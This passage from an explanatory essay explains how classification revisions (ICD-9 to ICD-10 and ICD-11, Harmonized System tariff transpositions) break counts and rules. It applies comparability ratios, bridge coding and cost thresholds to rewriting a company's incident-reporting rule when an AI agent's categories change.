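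Other rules concern what a coder may assume. If a certificate mentioned a fracture but not its cause, ICD-9 counted the death as a fall. ICD-10 doesn't make that assumption, and deaths from falls dropped by 16 percent. ICD-10 also requires an explicit statement that a vehicle was a *motor* vehicle, which gave motor vehicle accidents a ratio of 0.8527. US officials then decided to count accidents on a highway or road as motor vehicle accidents. That one instruction to coders removed most of the apparent break, raising the estimated ratio to 0.9754. The final ratio is 0.9527.

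The size of a break can also depend on how broad a category is. Deaths classified as chronic and unspecified bronchitis fell by 61 percent because ICD-10 puts bronchitis with obstructive lung disease under a different heading. Both headings belong to the group of chronic lower respiratory diseases, which grew by 5 percent. A rule that covers the whole group is therefore affected much less by this change than a rule about bronchitis.

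A few shifts came from errors in the decision tables, which assigned some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis to the codes for those diseases' aftereffects. Anderson and colleagues found these errors by looking at which codes the deaths had moved to, information the ratios alone would not have shown.

In April 2020, the World Health Organization told countries to attribute nearly every natural death to COVID-19 if the disease appeared in the main part of the death certificate. Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, reclassified all 51,288 Dutch certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19 and a natural death, using the ordinary ICD-10 rules. The edition and the disease's codes stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule for selecting the cause of death. The number of deaths attributed to COVID-19 was 48,042 under the special instruction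 and 25,173 under the ordinary rules, a ratio of 1.91.

Harteloh argues that the special instruction combined people who died *from* COVID-19 and people who died *with* it, and that the registry should have kept to its usual rules. The argument for the instruction is that health authorities needed to follow the spread of a new disease and did not want older illnesses to mask it. Both purposes are reasonable, but they require separate counts.

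The figure of 1.91 also depends on a judgment about the old rules, which did not mention COVID-19. Harteloh treated the disease like pneumonia, so that dementia or diabetes elsewhere on the certificate could take precedence. Without that step, the ordinary rules attribute 76 percent of the deaths to COVID-19 instead of 49 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.23. The incident desk would have to make a similar judgment if its bridge study included the payroll file pasted into an outside AI service, because the March definition doesn't clearly cover that case.

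### Equal totals, different incidents

A comparability ratio measures only the net change in a category, so it can be 1.00 however many cases have moved.

Suppose the company takes 1,000 past incidents and classifies them under both schemes. In this constructed example, the results are:

| Old category | External disclosure | Permission error | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 70 | 24 | 6 | 100 |
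| Access fault | 20 | 250 | 30 | 300 |
| Other | 10 | 26 | 564 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the company pairs data exposure with external disclosure, access fault with permission error, and the old "other" with the new one, every ratio is exactly 1.00, so the managers' monthly chart would show no break. But 30 of the 100 incidents that the reporting rule covered did not move to external disclosure. Of these, 24 are now permission errors, like the open payroll folder, and 6 are in "other", like the salary list on the printer. External disclosure now includes 30 other incidents that the rule did not cover before.

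Overall agreement has the same weakness as Reynolds's overall drift figure. It is 88 percent here, although 30 percent of the rule's cases have left. The most useful figure for the rule is the share of its old cases that stayed,

*a* / (*a* + *b*) = 70/100.

The company should report this next to the share of cases in the new category that were already in the old one, *a* / (*a* + *c*), which is also 70 percent here. With only 100 old exposures in the sample, each share has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points.

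Kidney cancer shows the same effect in real data. Its preliminary ratio was 1.0000, with a standard error of 0.0022. The formula for the standard error implies that roughly 220 deaths left the category and 220 entered it. In the fuller file, 348 left and 308 entered. These are a small part of about 11,000 deaths, but some other categories with ratios close to 1 changed much more.

Richardson's counts make it possible to compare the ratio with what happened to individual deaths:

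| Cause of death | Ratio | ICD-9 cases that stayed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide by firearm | 1.00 | 99.5% | 0.994 |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 1.00 | 87.1% | 0.870 |
| Malnutrition | 1.01 | 71.1% | 0.705 |
| Pneumonia | 0.69 | 67.7% | 0.974 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.58 | 96.7% | 0.612 |

Malnutrition closely resembles the constructed example. Its total rose by less than 1 percent, but 1,015 of its 3,507 deaths moved to other categories and 1,043 others moved in. Suicide by firearm has a similar ratio, but the deaths it includes hardly changed.

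Sensitivity, in the last column, is the share of a category's ICD-10 deaths that were also in that category under ICD-9, *a* / (*a* + *c*). It ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 across all the categories. The lowest figure was for land transport accidents not classed as motor vehicle accidents, where only 678 of the 2,610 ICD-10 deaths were also in that category under ICD-9.

Richardson treats ICD-10 as the standard and measures how well ICD-9 matches it. Someone with a rule written for ICD-9 needs the reverse comparison, with ICD-9 as the standard. Pneumonia's sensitivity of 0.974 means that nearly all the cases ICD-10 puts in the category were also there under ICD-9, but a rule about pneumonia still lost almost a third of its cases. A rule about Alzheimer's disease kept nearly all its old cases but now covers another 13,070 deaths.

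Specificity, the share of deaths outside an ICD-10 category that ICD-9 also placed outside it, was above 0.98 for every cause. But specificity can stay high even when many deaths leave a category. About 2.2 million of the deaths were not pneumonia deaths under ICD-10, so the 26,615 that ICD-9 had classified as pneumonia were only 1.2 percent of them.

### Comparing groups across a revision

A break can also make one group appear to be at higher or lower risk than another. Epidemiologists often report a relative risk, which is the risk in an exposed group divided by the risk in an unexposed one. If most deaths in the exposed group were coded under ICD-9 and most in the unexposed group under ICD-10, part of the difference in risk may come from the change of edition.

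In a study of workers at a factory that stopped using a solvent in the 1980s, most of the exposed workers might have died before 1999 and most of the unexposed ones later. Only 72 percent of the deaths that would be coded as renal failure under ICD-10 were coded that way under ICD-9. If every exposed death has an ICD-9 code and every unexposed death an ICD-10 code, a true relative risk of 2.0 will look like about 1.4. With the codes reversed, it will look like about 2.8.

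Richardson derives these limits from a more general calculation. Let *P*₁ be the share of deaths in the exposed group with ICD-9 codes, *P*₀ the share in the unexposed group, and *Se* the sensitivity. When specificity is close to 1, the estimated relative risk divided by the true one is approximately

[1 − *P*₁(1 − *Se*)] / [1 − *P*₀(1 − *Se*)].

If the shares are equal, the bias cancels out. If they are 80 and 20 percent, the relative risk for renal failure is multiplied by 0.82, so a relative risk of 2.0 becomes about 1.6. The multiplier can range from *Se* to 1/*Se*. For lung cancer, which the revision barely affected, even the worst case changes the estimate by only about 2 percent.

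When a category is not very comparable between ICD-9 and ICD-10, Richardson recommends classifying all the deaths under one edition. Analyzing the ICD-9 and ICD-10 years separately also avoids mixing the editions, but the results can be hard to interpret because other things may have changed between the two periods.

A company would run into this problem if one office adopted the agent's new categories in January and another in June. Any difference between their data exposure counts for the first half of the year would partly reflect the different schemes. Reclassifying all the incidents under one scheme is a simple solution, provided the company has kept the original descriptions.

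### Early results for ICD-11

ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, and countries are still moving to it. *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* (Anderson, 2023) lists a study comparing ICD-10 with ICD-11 among the tasks for the US transition. The previous transition, to ICD-10, took seven years from the publication of its list of codes, and most of the time and expense went into revising the coding software and its decision tables.

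Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026) report one of the first large comparisons of ICD-10 and ICD-11 in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10 to Classification*. They used both editions to classify 21,938 hospital deaths in Lebanon from 2022. The share attributed to noncommunicable diseases fell from 64.0 percent under ICD-10 to 41.3 percent under ICD-11, while the share with ill-defined causes rose from 12.7 to 33.5 percent. Deaths attributed to COVID-19 rose from 1,099 to 1,885, and deaths attributed to breast cancer fell from 301 to 100.

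These differences are too large to attribute to ICD-11 alone. The two editions are supposed to use the same rules for selecting the underlying cause, but the researchers used different programs, Iris for ICD-10 and DORIS for ICD-11. They think the change of program explains some of the discrepancies and recommend using the same one for both editions. DORIS also worked from descriptions of the ICD-10 codes, so it couldn't recover details those codes had left out.

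A third program, which grouped the results into broad causes, introduced another error. Lebanon had 414 diabetes deaths under ICD-10. Under ICD-11, it had 379 when the researchers used only the basic codes, but 90 when they used the more detailed ones. The grouping program had rejected many of the detailed codes for diabetes with complications as invalid. Anyone who looked only at the ratio of 90 to 414 might have concluded that ICD-11 defines diabetes very narrowly.

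*Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision* (Stausberg and Vogel, 2024) examined whether German electronic death certificates contain enough information for ICD-11. According to a peer review published with the study, *Coding diagnoses from the electronic death certificate with ICD-11*, 453 certificates were coded under both editions, with satisfactory results for more than 80 percent. A sample of that size can reveal practical problems, but it is too small to give reliable ratios for most causes of death.

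*Applying an ICD-10 to ICD-11 mapping tool to identify causes of death* used the World Health Organization's mapping tables on a year of deaths in Alberta and found an ICD-11 equivalent for 96.6 percent of the ICD-10 codes for adults. This is a useful check of the tables, but it isn't bridge coding, because nobody reread the death certificates. The result therefore doesn't show whether a coder using ICD-11 would have chosen the same causes from them.

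### When an AI agent does the classifying

Bridge coding used to be expensive because people had to build the coding software and deal with hundreds of thousands of rejected records. An AI agent can classify a company's entire archive under two schemes in much less time, so the company can repeat the study for every proposed revision before the agent starts using the new categories. Most of the remaining work is making sure the two sets of labels differ only because of the schemes.

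That requires a fixed classifier. The model, its settings, its general instructions and its search functions have to be the same for both runs, with only the category scheme changed. Lebanon's results show how hard it is to interpret a comparison without this. If the company is also replacing the model, it needs three sets of labels: the old model with the old scheme, the new model with the old scheme, and the new model with the new scheme. Suppose these find 100, 90 and 108 incidents in the category and its successor. The overall ratio of 1.08 is then the product of two others,

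108/100 = 90/100 × 108/90 = 0.90 × 1.20.

The new model reduced the count by 10 percent, and the new scheme raised it by 20 percent. With only the first and last counts, the company would have seen an 8 percent increase and underestimated both changes.

The agent should also classify each incident in two separate sessions, working from the original description. If it can see the old label, it may translate the label without rereading the incident, and the study becomes a mapping exercise like the one in Alberta.

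The company still needs to run the old scheme twice as a baseline, since even a fixed model can label the same incident differently. If 6 of the 100 data exposures get a different label the second time, some of the 30 that moved under the new scheme probably did so by chance. Subtracting 6 from 30 doesn't give the exact number moved by the new definitions, because they may also move some of the unstable incidents. Classifying each incident several times and keeping the most common label reduces the effect of chance.

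An agent can classify incidents consistently and still be inaccurate. A model that largely ignores new definitions, as Alloula and colleagues' AI judges did, would make the break look small. People who know both schemes should therefore classify a sample of incidents, and the company should check the agent's accuracy against their answers separately for each scheme. If the agent is 95 percent accurate under the old scheme and 80 percent under the new one, many of the apparent moves between categories will be errors.

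It also helps to let the agent decline to answer. The US programs rejected records they couldn't process, which at least showed where people were needed. A language model may give every incident a plausible label unless its instructions allow it to answer "cannot tell". France's cause-of-death office also divides the work between software and people. In *Combining deep neural networks, a rule-based expert system and targeted manual coding*, Martin, Zambetta and colleagues describe a system that uses neural networks and fixed rules, with human coders for selected certificates. A bridge study of such a system should include the human coding, since those certificates may be the most likely to change category.

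Checking by people is still expensive, so the choice of incidents matters. A purely random sample wastes most of the effort on common incidents that the rule doesn't concern. Suppose the archive has 50,000 incidents, of which 1,000 are data exposures. A random sample of 1,500 would contain only about 30 exposures. The company can instead take 500 incidents from each old category and then weight the results:

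| Old category | Incidents in archive | Sampled | Now external disclosures | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 700 |
| Access fault | 9,000 | 500 | 10 | 180 |
| Other | 40,000 | 500 | 1 | 80 |

The estimated number of external disclosures is 960, so the ratio is 0.96. Oversampling gives a precise figure for the exposures that stayed, but the estimate of new arrivals is imprecise because it depends on a single incident from "other", which represents 80 in the archive. If the sample had contained no such incidents, the ratio would have been 0.88, and with three it would have been 1.12.

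A better plan is to have the agent classify the whole archive under both schemes. People can then check a large share of the incidents that the rule seems to start or stop covering, and a smaller sample of the rest. The second sample is necessary because the agent may have missed some changes.

A random sample can miss rare kinds of incident within a category. If open internal folders make up 5 percent of data exposures, the company has to sample 59 exposures to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The company would do better to search the archive for such folders and add several to the sample, without counting them in the ratio.

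Small counts can also be the most important result. Anderson and colleagues generally left out ratios based on a count below 20 because they are unreliable, but made exceptions for two causes of infant death. Under ICD-10, the number of deaths classified as birth trauma fell from 113 to 5, and the number classified as infectious diarrhea and gastroenteritis fell from 144 to none. A company that automatically hid every category with fewer than 20 new cases would miss a rule that had stopped applying to anything.

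## Rewriting a rule in the new categories

Once the company knows which new categories cover its old data exposures, it can rewrite the reporting rule to use them. Governments do the same with tariff promises each time the HS changes. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promises the other members a maximum duty, called a bound rate, on the goods in its tariff schedule. The schedule cites HS codes, so after a revision some promises refer to categories that customs officers no longer use. Officials then rewrite the commitment in the new categories without changing what the country has committed to, a process called transposition.

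Rewriting tariff schedules in new categories is a lot of work. Yu (2008), in *The Harmonized System*, counts more than 700,000 tariff lines in the WTO's database of schedules. The 1996, 2002 and 2007 amendments to the Harmonized System (HS) each affected between 8 and 15 percent of subheadings. In 1983, as governments prepared to move their schedules to the HS, they settled the main principle that existing promises should stay as they were.

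### Three easy cases and a mixture

Vallipuram's *Guidelines for Transposing Tariff Commitments* works through examples for officials of PACER Plus, a trade agreement among Australia, New Zealand and several Pacific island countries. The agreement requires them to transpose commitments neutrally and without impairing market access.

When one new category replaces exactly one old category, the official only has to copy the rule across. The 2017 edition of the HS renumbered cocaine and related substances from 2939.91 to 2939.71. Solomon Islands had promised a duty that starts at 10 percent and falls in steps to zero, so the official copies the rate and the whole timetable to the new number.

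When a category is split, the rule has to be copied to each new category. The old subheading 0805.20 covered mandarins, clementines and similar citrus hybrids. The 2017 edition puts mandarins in 0805.21, clementines in 0805.22 and the rest in 0805.29. Solomon Islands had promised 10 percent on the old category, so all three new subheadings get 10 percent and the same timetable. The main danger is leaving one out. If an official copied the promise only to mandarins, it would no longer cover clementine exporters.

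A merger is just as easy if the old promises were identical. The same edition combined two subheadings for developed photographic plates and film, one for offset printing and one for other uses, because there was little trade in them. Solomon Islands had promised 10 percent on both, so the new subheading, 3705.00, also gets 10 percent.

Yu's example of a mixture concerns horses and donkeys. The 1996 edition had separate subheadings for pure-bred breeding horses, other horses, and a group made up of asses, mules and hinnies. The 2002 edition kept the distinction between breeding animals and others but dropped the one between horses and asses. With illustrative duties of 10, 20 and 5 percent on the three old subheadings, each new subheading contains goods with two different rates:

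| New subheading | Goods it contains | Old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0101.10, pure-bred breeding animals | Pure-bred horses | 10% |
| 0101.10, pure-bred breeding animals | Pure-bred asses | 5% |
| 0101.90, other | Other horses | 20% |
| 0101.90, other | Other asses, mules and hinnies | 5% |

The WTO Secretariat, which has transposed most developing countries' schedules since 2005, developed a three-step procedure that separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

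1. For each new subheading whose contents have changed, list every old tariff line that might contribute goods to it. These are the candidate lines.
2. If all the candidates carry the same commitment, let software combine them into one new line.
3. If they differ, have an expert read the national descriptions, drop the candidates that don't belong, and write new lines for the rest.

The third step sometimes resolves an apparent conflict. In one of Yu's illustrations, an old subheading with one line at 10 percent and another at 20 percent splits into two new subheadings. Both lines are candidates for both new subheadings. An expert who reads the descriptions finds that one new subheading takes goods only from the 20 percent line, so it needs only one rate.

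A company could automate the first two steps for its own rules. If an agent merges two categories that every rule treats alike, nobody has to study the merger. This would not help the incident desk, because each of its new categories combines incidents that the reporting rule treated differently.

### When 10 percent and 5 percent become one line

Suppose Solomon Islands had promised 10 percent on film for offset printing and 5 percent on other film. The merged subheading can't have both rates unless the country divides it again. Vallipuram quotes the WTO's procedures for the 2022 edition, which offer four methods for choosing a single rate:

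- apply the lowest of the old rates;
- apply the old rate of the line with the majority of trade;
- apply the average of the old rates, weighted by trade;
- apply the simple average, if there is no basis for a reasonably accurate division of the trade.

To see how much the choice matters, assume that the country imports $3 million of offset film and $1 million of other film a year, and that it charges the full bound rate. The trade-weighted average is then

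(3 × 10% + 1 × 5%) / 4 = 8.75%.

If imports stay the same, the methods give these results:

| Method | New rate | Duty on offset film | Duty on other film | Total duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 10% and 5% | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Lowest rate | 5% | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Majority of trade | 10% | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Trade-weighted average | 8.75% | $262,500 | $87,500 | $350,000 |
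| Simple average | 7.5% | $225,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |

Applying the lowest rate breaks no promise to exporters, but the government gives up $150,000 a year. Under the majority method, offset film keeps its rate while the duty on other film doubles. The weighted average leaves total revenue unchanged, but exporters of other film face a duty 75 percent higher than they were promised, and exporters of offset film get a cut that nobody negotiated.

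The procedures also mention a fifth option, which the Secretariat suggested for special cases in the 2017 transposition. It applies the rate that occurs most often among the old lines. It can't be used with one line at 10 percent and one at 5 percent, because neither rate occurs more often.

A government that uses any of these methods must say which one it used for each tariff line and, unless it chose the lowest rate, explain why. If it used the majority or trade-weighted method, it must also supply import data for the last three available years. These requirements sensibly put the burden of proof on a government whose choice might harm others.

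Vallipuram also applies the methods to a larger case from Samoa's schedule. In the 2022 edition, subheading 3808.59, which covers certain hazardous pesticides, gained products from five neighboring subheadings. Nine old national lines contribute to it, seven with a duty of 8 percent and two with 5 percent. Using invented trade figures, Vallipuram gets 5 percent with the lowest rate, 8 percent with the majority method, 7.4 percent with the weighted average and 7.3 percent with the simple average.

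The weighted average in this example is flawed because it uses all imports under the five neighboring subheadings, although only some of their products moved. If 2 percent of those imports had moved, along with all the goods already in 3808.59, the average would be 7.9 percent. The simple average is flawed because it depends on how many lines a country has. Samoa divides insecticides into two lines at 5 percent. If it had one line instead, the average would rise from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, though the goods and duties would be the same.

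Yu points out that averaging doesn't work for duties that are not percentages, such as a fixed sum per kilogram. It also doesn't work when some goods have a bound rate and others have no promised rate. The 1983 decision called for renegotiation when a merger combined bound with unbound goods, or goods with different duties.

### Keeping a finer line

A country can avoid choosing a single rate by dividing the new category again. It could add two digits to 3705.00 to create one line for offset film at 10 percent and another for other film at 5 percent, so that every exporter keeps its old rate. According to *The Administration of the Vocabulary of International Trade*, WTO members should create such lines where necessary, and may change a commitment only if keeping it would make the national tariff unduly complex.

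The finer lines can become a nuisance. The horses and donkeys would need four lines, two of which preserve a distinction that the HS dropped because there was so little trade in donkeys. Yu reports that the 2002 changes to chemical waste and paper required complicated codes and obscure technical descriptions. The descriptions differed from those in the tariffs that customs officers applied, and some of the lines probably covered little or no trade.

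Members of the WTO's Information Technology Agreement faced the same trade-off. They had abolished duties on products in a list that cited the 1996 edition. The 2007 edition introduced five subheadings for machines that make semiconductors and flat panel displays, but these also included some machines outside the agreement, which an exact transposition would have to exclude one by one. Yu suggests that members might do better to redefine the list in the new categories and accept some unimportant additions, even though this would require negotiation. That seems reasonable as long as everyone understands that this changes the agreement slightly rather than just translating it.

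By contrast, the list of goods in the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft was fairly easy to transpose. Within each subheading it names, it covers only products for use in civil aircraft or ground flying trainers. The same plastic tube qualifies if it is for an aircraft but not if it is for a factory. When the HS changed, officials could replace the old codes with all the new ones that might contain such products, because the criterion about use still excluded everything else. The incident rule could also use broad categories to find possible cases and a separate criterion to determine which ones count.

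### Review, objection and renegotiation

Other countries can check a transposition before it becomes binding. The government, or the Secretariat on its behalf, prepares the new lines and a table linking them to the old ones, and must point out any change in the scope of a commitment. All WTO members may then review the draft and object. If none objects, the Secretariat circulates the changes, and the Director-General certifies them after three months.

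Objections can hold up a schedule for a long time. The United Kingdom submitted a full schedule in July 2018, and it still faces reservations. It appears in the WTO's *1980 Procedures*, a list of all kinds of changes to schedules.

If the new categories reduce the value of a promise, the countries that lose can seek negotiations under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *The Administration of the Vocabulary of International Trade* explains that members have this right if they originally negotiated the concession or are principal suppliers of the product. The negotiations aim to maintain the general level of mutual concessions. A country that raises its duty on film might therefore offer a lower duty on something else that the same exporters sell.

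The WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations Under Article XXVIII* (2026) counts 58 renegotiations that members have started or concluded since 1995, some of which have lasted years. They cover much more than HS changes, including duties on garlic, bananas and butter. One that arose from the HS began in 1990, when Bangladesh was introducing the system, and five other members claimed an interest. The right to renegotiate probably matters even when nobody uses it, because a government that expects a demand for compensation has a reason to choose a less harmful rate.

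Most transpositions that reach the final stage succeed. The WTO's *HS Transpositions* lists 536 under the certification procedure. The Director-General has certified 529 of them, two are in the three-month waiting period, four face reservations, and members have withdrawn one. But these figures don't include schedules still in preparation or under earlier review, so they are a poor measure of how long the whole process takes.

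Rewriting a rule in new categories can take decades. China's transposition to the 2002 edition entered the certification procedure in March 2019, and its record was last updated in February 2026, 24 years after that edition took effect. South Korea's transposition to the 2012 edition entered the procedure in January 2026. More than twenty countries' transpositions to the 2022 edition entered it the next month, four years after that edition took effect. *Situation of Schedules of WTO Members* (WTO, 2021) reports similar delays with the 2017 edition. By April 2021, reviewers had approved 54 schedules for that edition, compared with 116 for the 2002 edition.

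Ideally, a country would transpose its promises before its customs officers start using the new codes, but it usually happens afterwards. The WTO covers the gap with waivers that suspend the obligation to keep duties within the limits in the schedule. In 2021, a waiver for the 2017 edition covered 31 members, counting the European Union as one.

A waiver makes the delay lawful but leaves exporters with a weaker guarantee in the meantime. A company can avoid this by keeping the old scheme running until someone has rewritten every rule that depends on it.

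The next edition of the Harmonized System (HS), which customs authorities will have to apply, takes effect on January 1, 2028. The WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) describes 299 sets of changes, which create 428 subheadings and delete 172. Vaccines move from heading 30.02 to two new headings, one for human vaccines and one for other vaccines. A country that has promised the same duty on all vaccines can copy that promise to the new tariff lines.

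Dietary supplements will be harder. They get a new heading, 21.07, which settles old disputes about whether some products are foods or medicines. Suppose a country has promised a duty of zero on the supplements it used to class as medicines and 15 percent on those it classed as foods. The lowest-rate method would then remove the duty on all of them.

### Automated transposition

Software can already do much of the matching. Bayona (2025), in *Beyond six digits*, tested a system that links national tariff lines in one edition of the HS to those in another. It works in three rounds:

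1. Match codes that have a single counterpart in the other edition.
2. Match lines that have exactly the same description.
3. For the remaining lines, use the official six-digit correspondence and look for the most similar description.

In the third round, the system turns each description into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity,

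cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Bayona tried two ways of making the vectors. TF-IDF counts the words in a description and gives more weight to words that are rare in the other descriptions. Sentence-BERT, or SBERT, is a language model whose vectors reflect meaning, so two descriptions can have similar vectors even if they use different words.

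The tests covered one economy with standardized descriptions and another with more detailed, technical ones. For a set of about 10,000 codes, the system was 99.6 percent accurate in the simple case and 98.8 percent in the complex one. It reduced the work from two or three weeks to about half a day. SBERT generally did better than TF-IDF, but adding the text of the subheadings tended to make it less accurate. TF-IDF did better on some highly technical tariffs, perhaps because exact chemical or mechanical terms matter more there than general meaning.

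These accuracy rates correspond to about 40 and 120 wrong codes. The first two rounds, which use no AI, produce most of the correct matches, so the overall rate is a poor measure of accuracy on the difficult lines. If a revision affected 1,000 of the 10,000 codes and all the errors were among them, the error rates for affected codes would be 4 and 12 percent. The real rates could be lower, but anyone who relies on such a system for a rule should ask for the error rate on affected codes.

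The consequences of an error also depend on what the table is for. The chapter *Motivation* (2025) explains that the WTO needs these matches for its statistical work, including its work on regional trade agreements. A few wrong lines may hardly affect a trade statistic, but in a binding schedule each of them could change what a country has promised. Even for statistical work, the chapter *Tariff Verification* (2025) concludes that people have to check the results. And even with a perfect match between old and new lines, someone would have to choose between 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 10 percent as the rate after a merger.

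This design has another problem with an AI agent's categories, which can keep their names while their contents change. The incident desk has a category called "other" in both schemes, so a system that matched names first would link the two and miss the incidents that entered or left the category. Official tables show such changes for the HS, but a company has to compare the contents of its own categories before it lets software match their names.

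### Four ways to rewrite the incident rule

The bridge study of 1,000 incidents contained 100 data exposures under the old scheme. Under the new one, 70 of them are external disclosures, 24 are permission errors and 6 are "other". If the company can use only whole categories, it has three serious options. It can also keep the old classifier just for this rule:

| What a human receives | Reports | Old data exposures caught | Needless reports |
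|---|---|---|---|
| External disclosures | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| External disclosures and permission errors | 400 | 94 | 306 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Whatever the old classifier labels a data exposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The old classifier gets a perfect score because the comparison uses its own labels as the standard. Those labels may be wrong about some incidents, and a second run may not reproduce them all. The comparison shows only that the old classifier preserves the old rule's coverage better than any choice of new categories.

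If the company has to choose among whole categories, it needs to decide how much worse it is to miss a data exposure than to send a needless report. Let a needless report cost 1 and a miss cost *k*. Consider a new category with *n* incidents, of which a share *p* were data exposures under the old scheme. Reporting the category costs *n*(1 − *p*), because that many reports are needless. Leaving it out costs *nkp*. Reporting is at least as good when

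*kp* ≥ 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *k*).

The share is 0.70 for external disclosures, 0.08 for permission errors and 0.01 for "other". With *k* = 20, the threshold is about 0.048, so the company should report permission errors as well as external disclosures. With *k* = 10, the threshold is about 0.091, and it should report only external disclosures. The total costs confirm this:

| What a human receives | Cost if *k* = 10 | Cost if *k* = 20 |
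|---|---|---|
| External disclosures | 330 | 630 |
| External disclosures and permission errors | 366 | 426 |
| All incidents | 900 | 900 |

Managers may find it hard to choose a value for *k* in the abstract. It is easier to tell them that adding permission errors would catch 24 more exposures but produce 276 needless reports, or 11.5 per exposure caught, and that adding "other" would produce 99 per exposure caught. They can then decide whether either addition is worthwhile.

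The threshold also allows the incident rule to be compared with the tariff methods. Choosing the rate that applied to the majority of trade resembles setting *k* to 1, since the company would report a category only if at least half of its incidents were data exposures. Choosing the lowest rate is the outer approximation again and resembles a very high *k*, because it protects everyone who had a promise, whatever it costs the government. Averaging has no useful counterpart. The company could report a random 8 percent of permission errors, which would produce about as many reports as the category has exposures, but those reports would catch only about 2 of the 24 exposures.

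The calculation depends on *p*, which is only an estimate. With 24 exposures among 300 permission errors, the margin of error on the share is about 3 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 11 percent. For values of *k* between about 8 and 19, including *k* = 10, the company therefore can't be confident which choice is better. Classifying more permission errors would make the estimate more precise.

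A single *k* also weights all misses equally. The 24 missing permission errors may include every payroll folder left open inside the company. Missing a whole kind of incident is probably worse than missing 24 scattered ones, because the person who receives the reports would never learn that the problem exists. Each needless report can also do more harm as they accumulate, because someone who reads 100 reports carefully may skim 400 and overlook some of the exposures.

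A finer distinction could avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose 40 of the 300 permission errors involve protected data. These are the 24 old data exposures and 16 harmless cases, such as an accountant who lost access to the payroll folder. If the agent records "permission error involving protected data" as a subcategory, 60 percent of the incidents in it are old data exposures. The company can report this subcategory together with external disclosures and catch 94 exposures with 140 reports instead of 400. The agent has to make one more distinction for each permission error, which is little work compared with reading 260 needless reports.

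The finer line still misses the six exposures in "other". Until the company has a reliable line for those as well, it can combine the new categories with the old classifier:

*Report to a human within a day every external disclosure, and every other incident that the March classifier labels a data exposure or cannot classify.*

If the March classifier labels everything in the study as it did before, this rule produces 130 reports and catches all 100 exposures. Thirty of the reports are needless, but the rule still partly works if the classifier fails and nobody notices. The human would still receive the 70 exposures that are external disclosures, whereas a rule that relied on the March classifier alone would send nothing.

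Before the company drops the March classifier, it should test how well the agent applies the rule's own criteria to the 30 exposures not categorized as external disclosures, and to new incidents that weren't used in writing the finer lines.

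## Keeping metrics comparable across a revision

A rewritten rule handles individual incidents, but the company's managers also track a monthly count. If they chart this year's external disclosures alongside last year's data exposures, part of any rise or fall will come from the change in categories. They can adjust for this using the comparability ratio from bridge coding.

### Adjusting the old figures

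The simplest method multiplies each old figure by the ratio *C*:

adjusted old count = old count × *C*.

Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* does this for the state's deaths before and after the 1999 switch to ICD-10. Wisconsin had 317 deaths from septicemia in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an apparent rise of 19 percent. The national ratio is 1.19, so the figure to compare with 1999 is about 377, and the number of deaths hardly changed. (Wisconsin gives 379, evidently because it used the unrounded ratio.)

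For some causes, the adjustment reverses the trend:

| Cause of death | 1998, ICD-9 | 1998, adjusted | 1999, ICD-10 | Change before adjustment | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 317 | 379 | 376 | +19% | −1% |
| Pneumonia | 1,806 | 1,256 | 1,306 | −28% | +4% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 513 | 797 | 1,169 | +128% | +47% |
| Drug-induced deaths | 228 | 272 | 239 | +5% | −12% |

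Wisconsin also calculates a 95 percent range for the adjusted septicemia figure, from 375.3 to 382.7, and concludes that mortality didn't change substantially because 376 falls inside it. But this range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. The number of deaths also varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count, or about 19 here. A count of 400 would have fallen well outside Wisconsin's range without being good evidence of a real increase. The drop in drug-induced deaths from 272 to 239 could also be due to chance.

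### Targets and alarm thresholds

Suppose Wisconsin had set a target in 1998 of cutting pneumonia deaths by 20 percent within a year. The unadjusted count of 1,806 deaths would give a target of 1,445, which the 1999 count of 1,306 would seem to beat easily. The adjusted count of 1,256 would give a target of 1,005, which the state would have missed by about 300 deaths. Whoever adjusts the series has to adjust every target that refers to it. Replacing the baseline is enough if the target is a percentage, but a target written as a number of cases has to be recalculated.

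Multiplying an alarm threshold by the ratio can give the wrong threshold. Suppose the incident desk averages 16 data exposures a month and raises an alarm at 28, which is three standard deviations above the average (16 + 3 × √16). A new, broader category averages 36, so the ratio is 2.25. Multiplying the old threshold by 2.25 gives 63, but three standard deviations above the new average is 54 (36 + 3 × √36). With the threshold at 63, the desk would ignore some months that it would previously have investigated.

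### Where a ratio stops working

A ratio describes one set of records, and it can be wrong for another country, age group or period.

In *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* (2014), van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues estimated ratios for the switch to ICD-10 in three countries. The ratio for infectious diseases was 1.22 in Canada and 1.26 in Italy but 0.92 in the Netherlands. For respiratory diseases, it was 0.78 in Canada and 1.10 in Italy. One likely reason for these differences is that Dutch staff coded every certificate by hand, Italy relied almost entirely on software, and Canada used both. Wisconsin's use of national ratios is probably safer, if its doctors fill in certificates much as doctors elsewhere in the country do.

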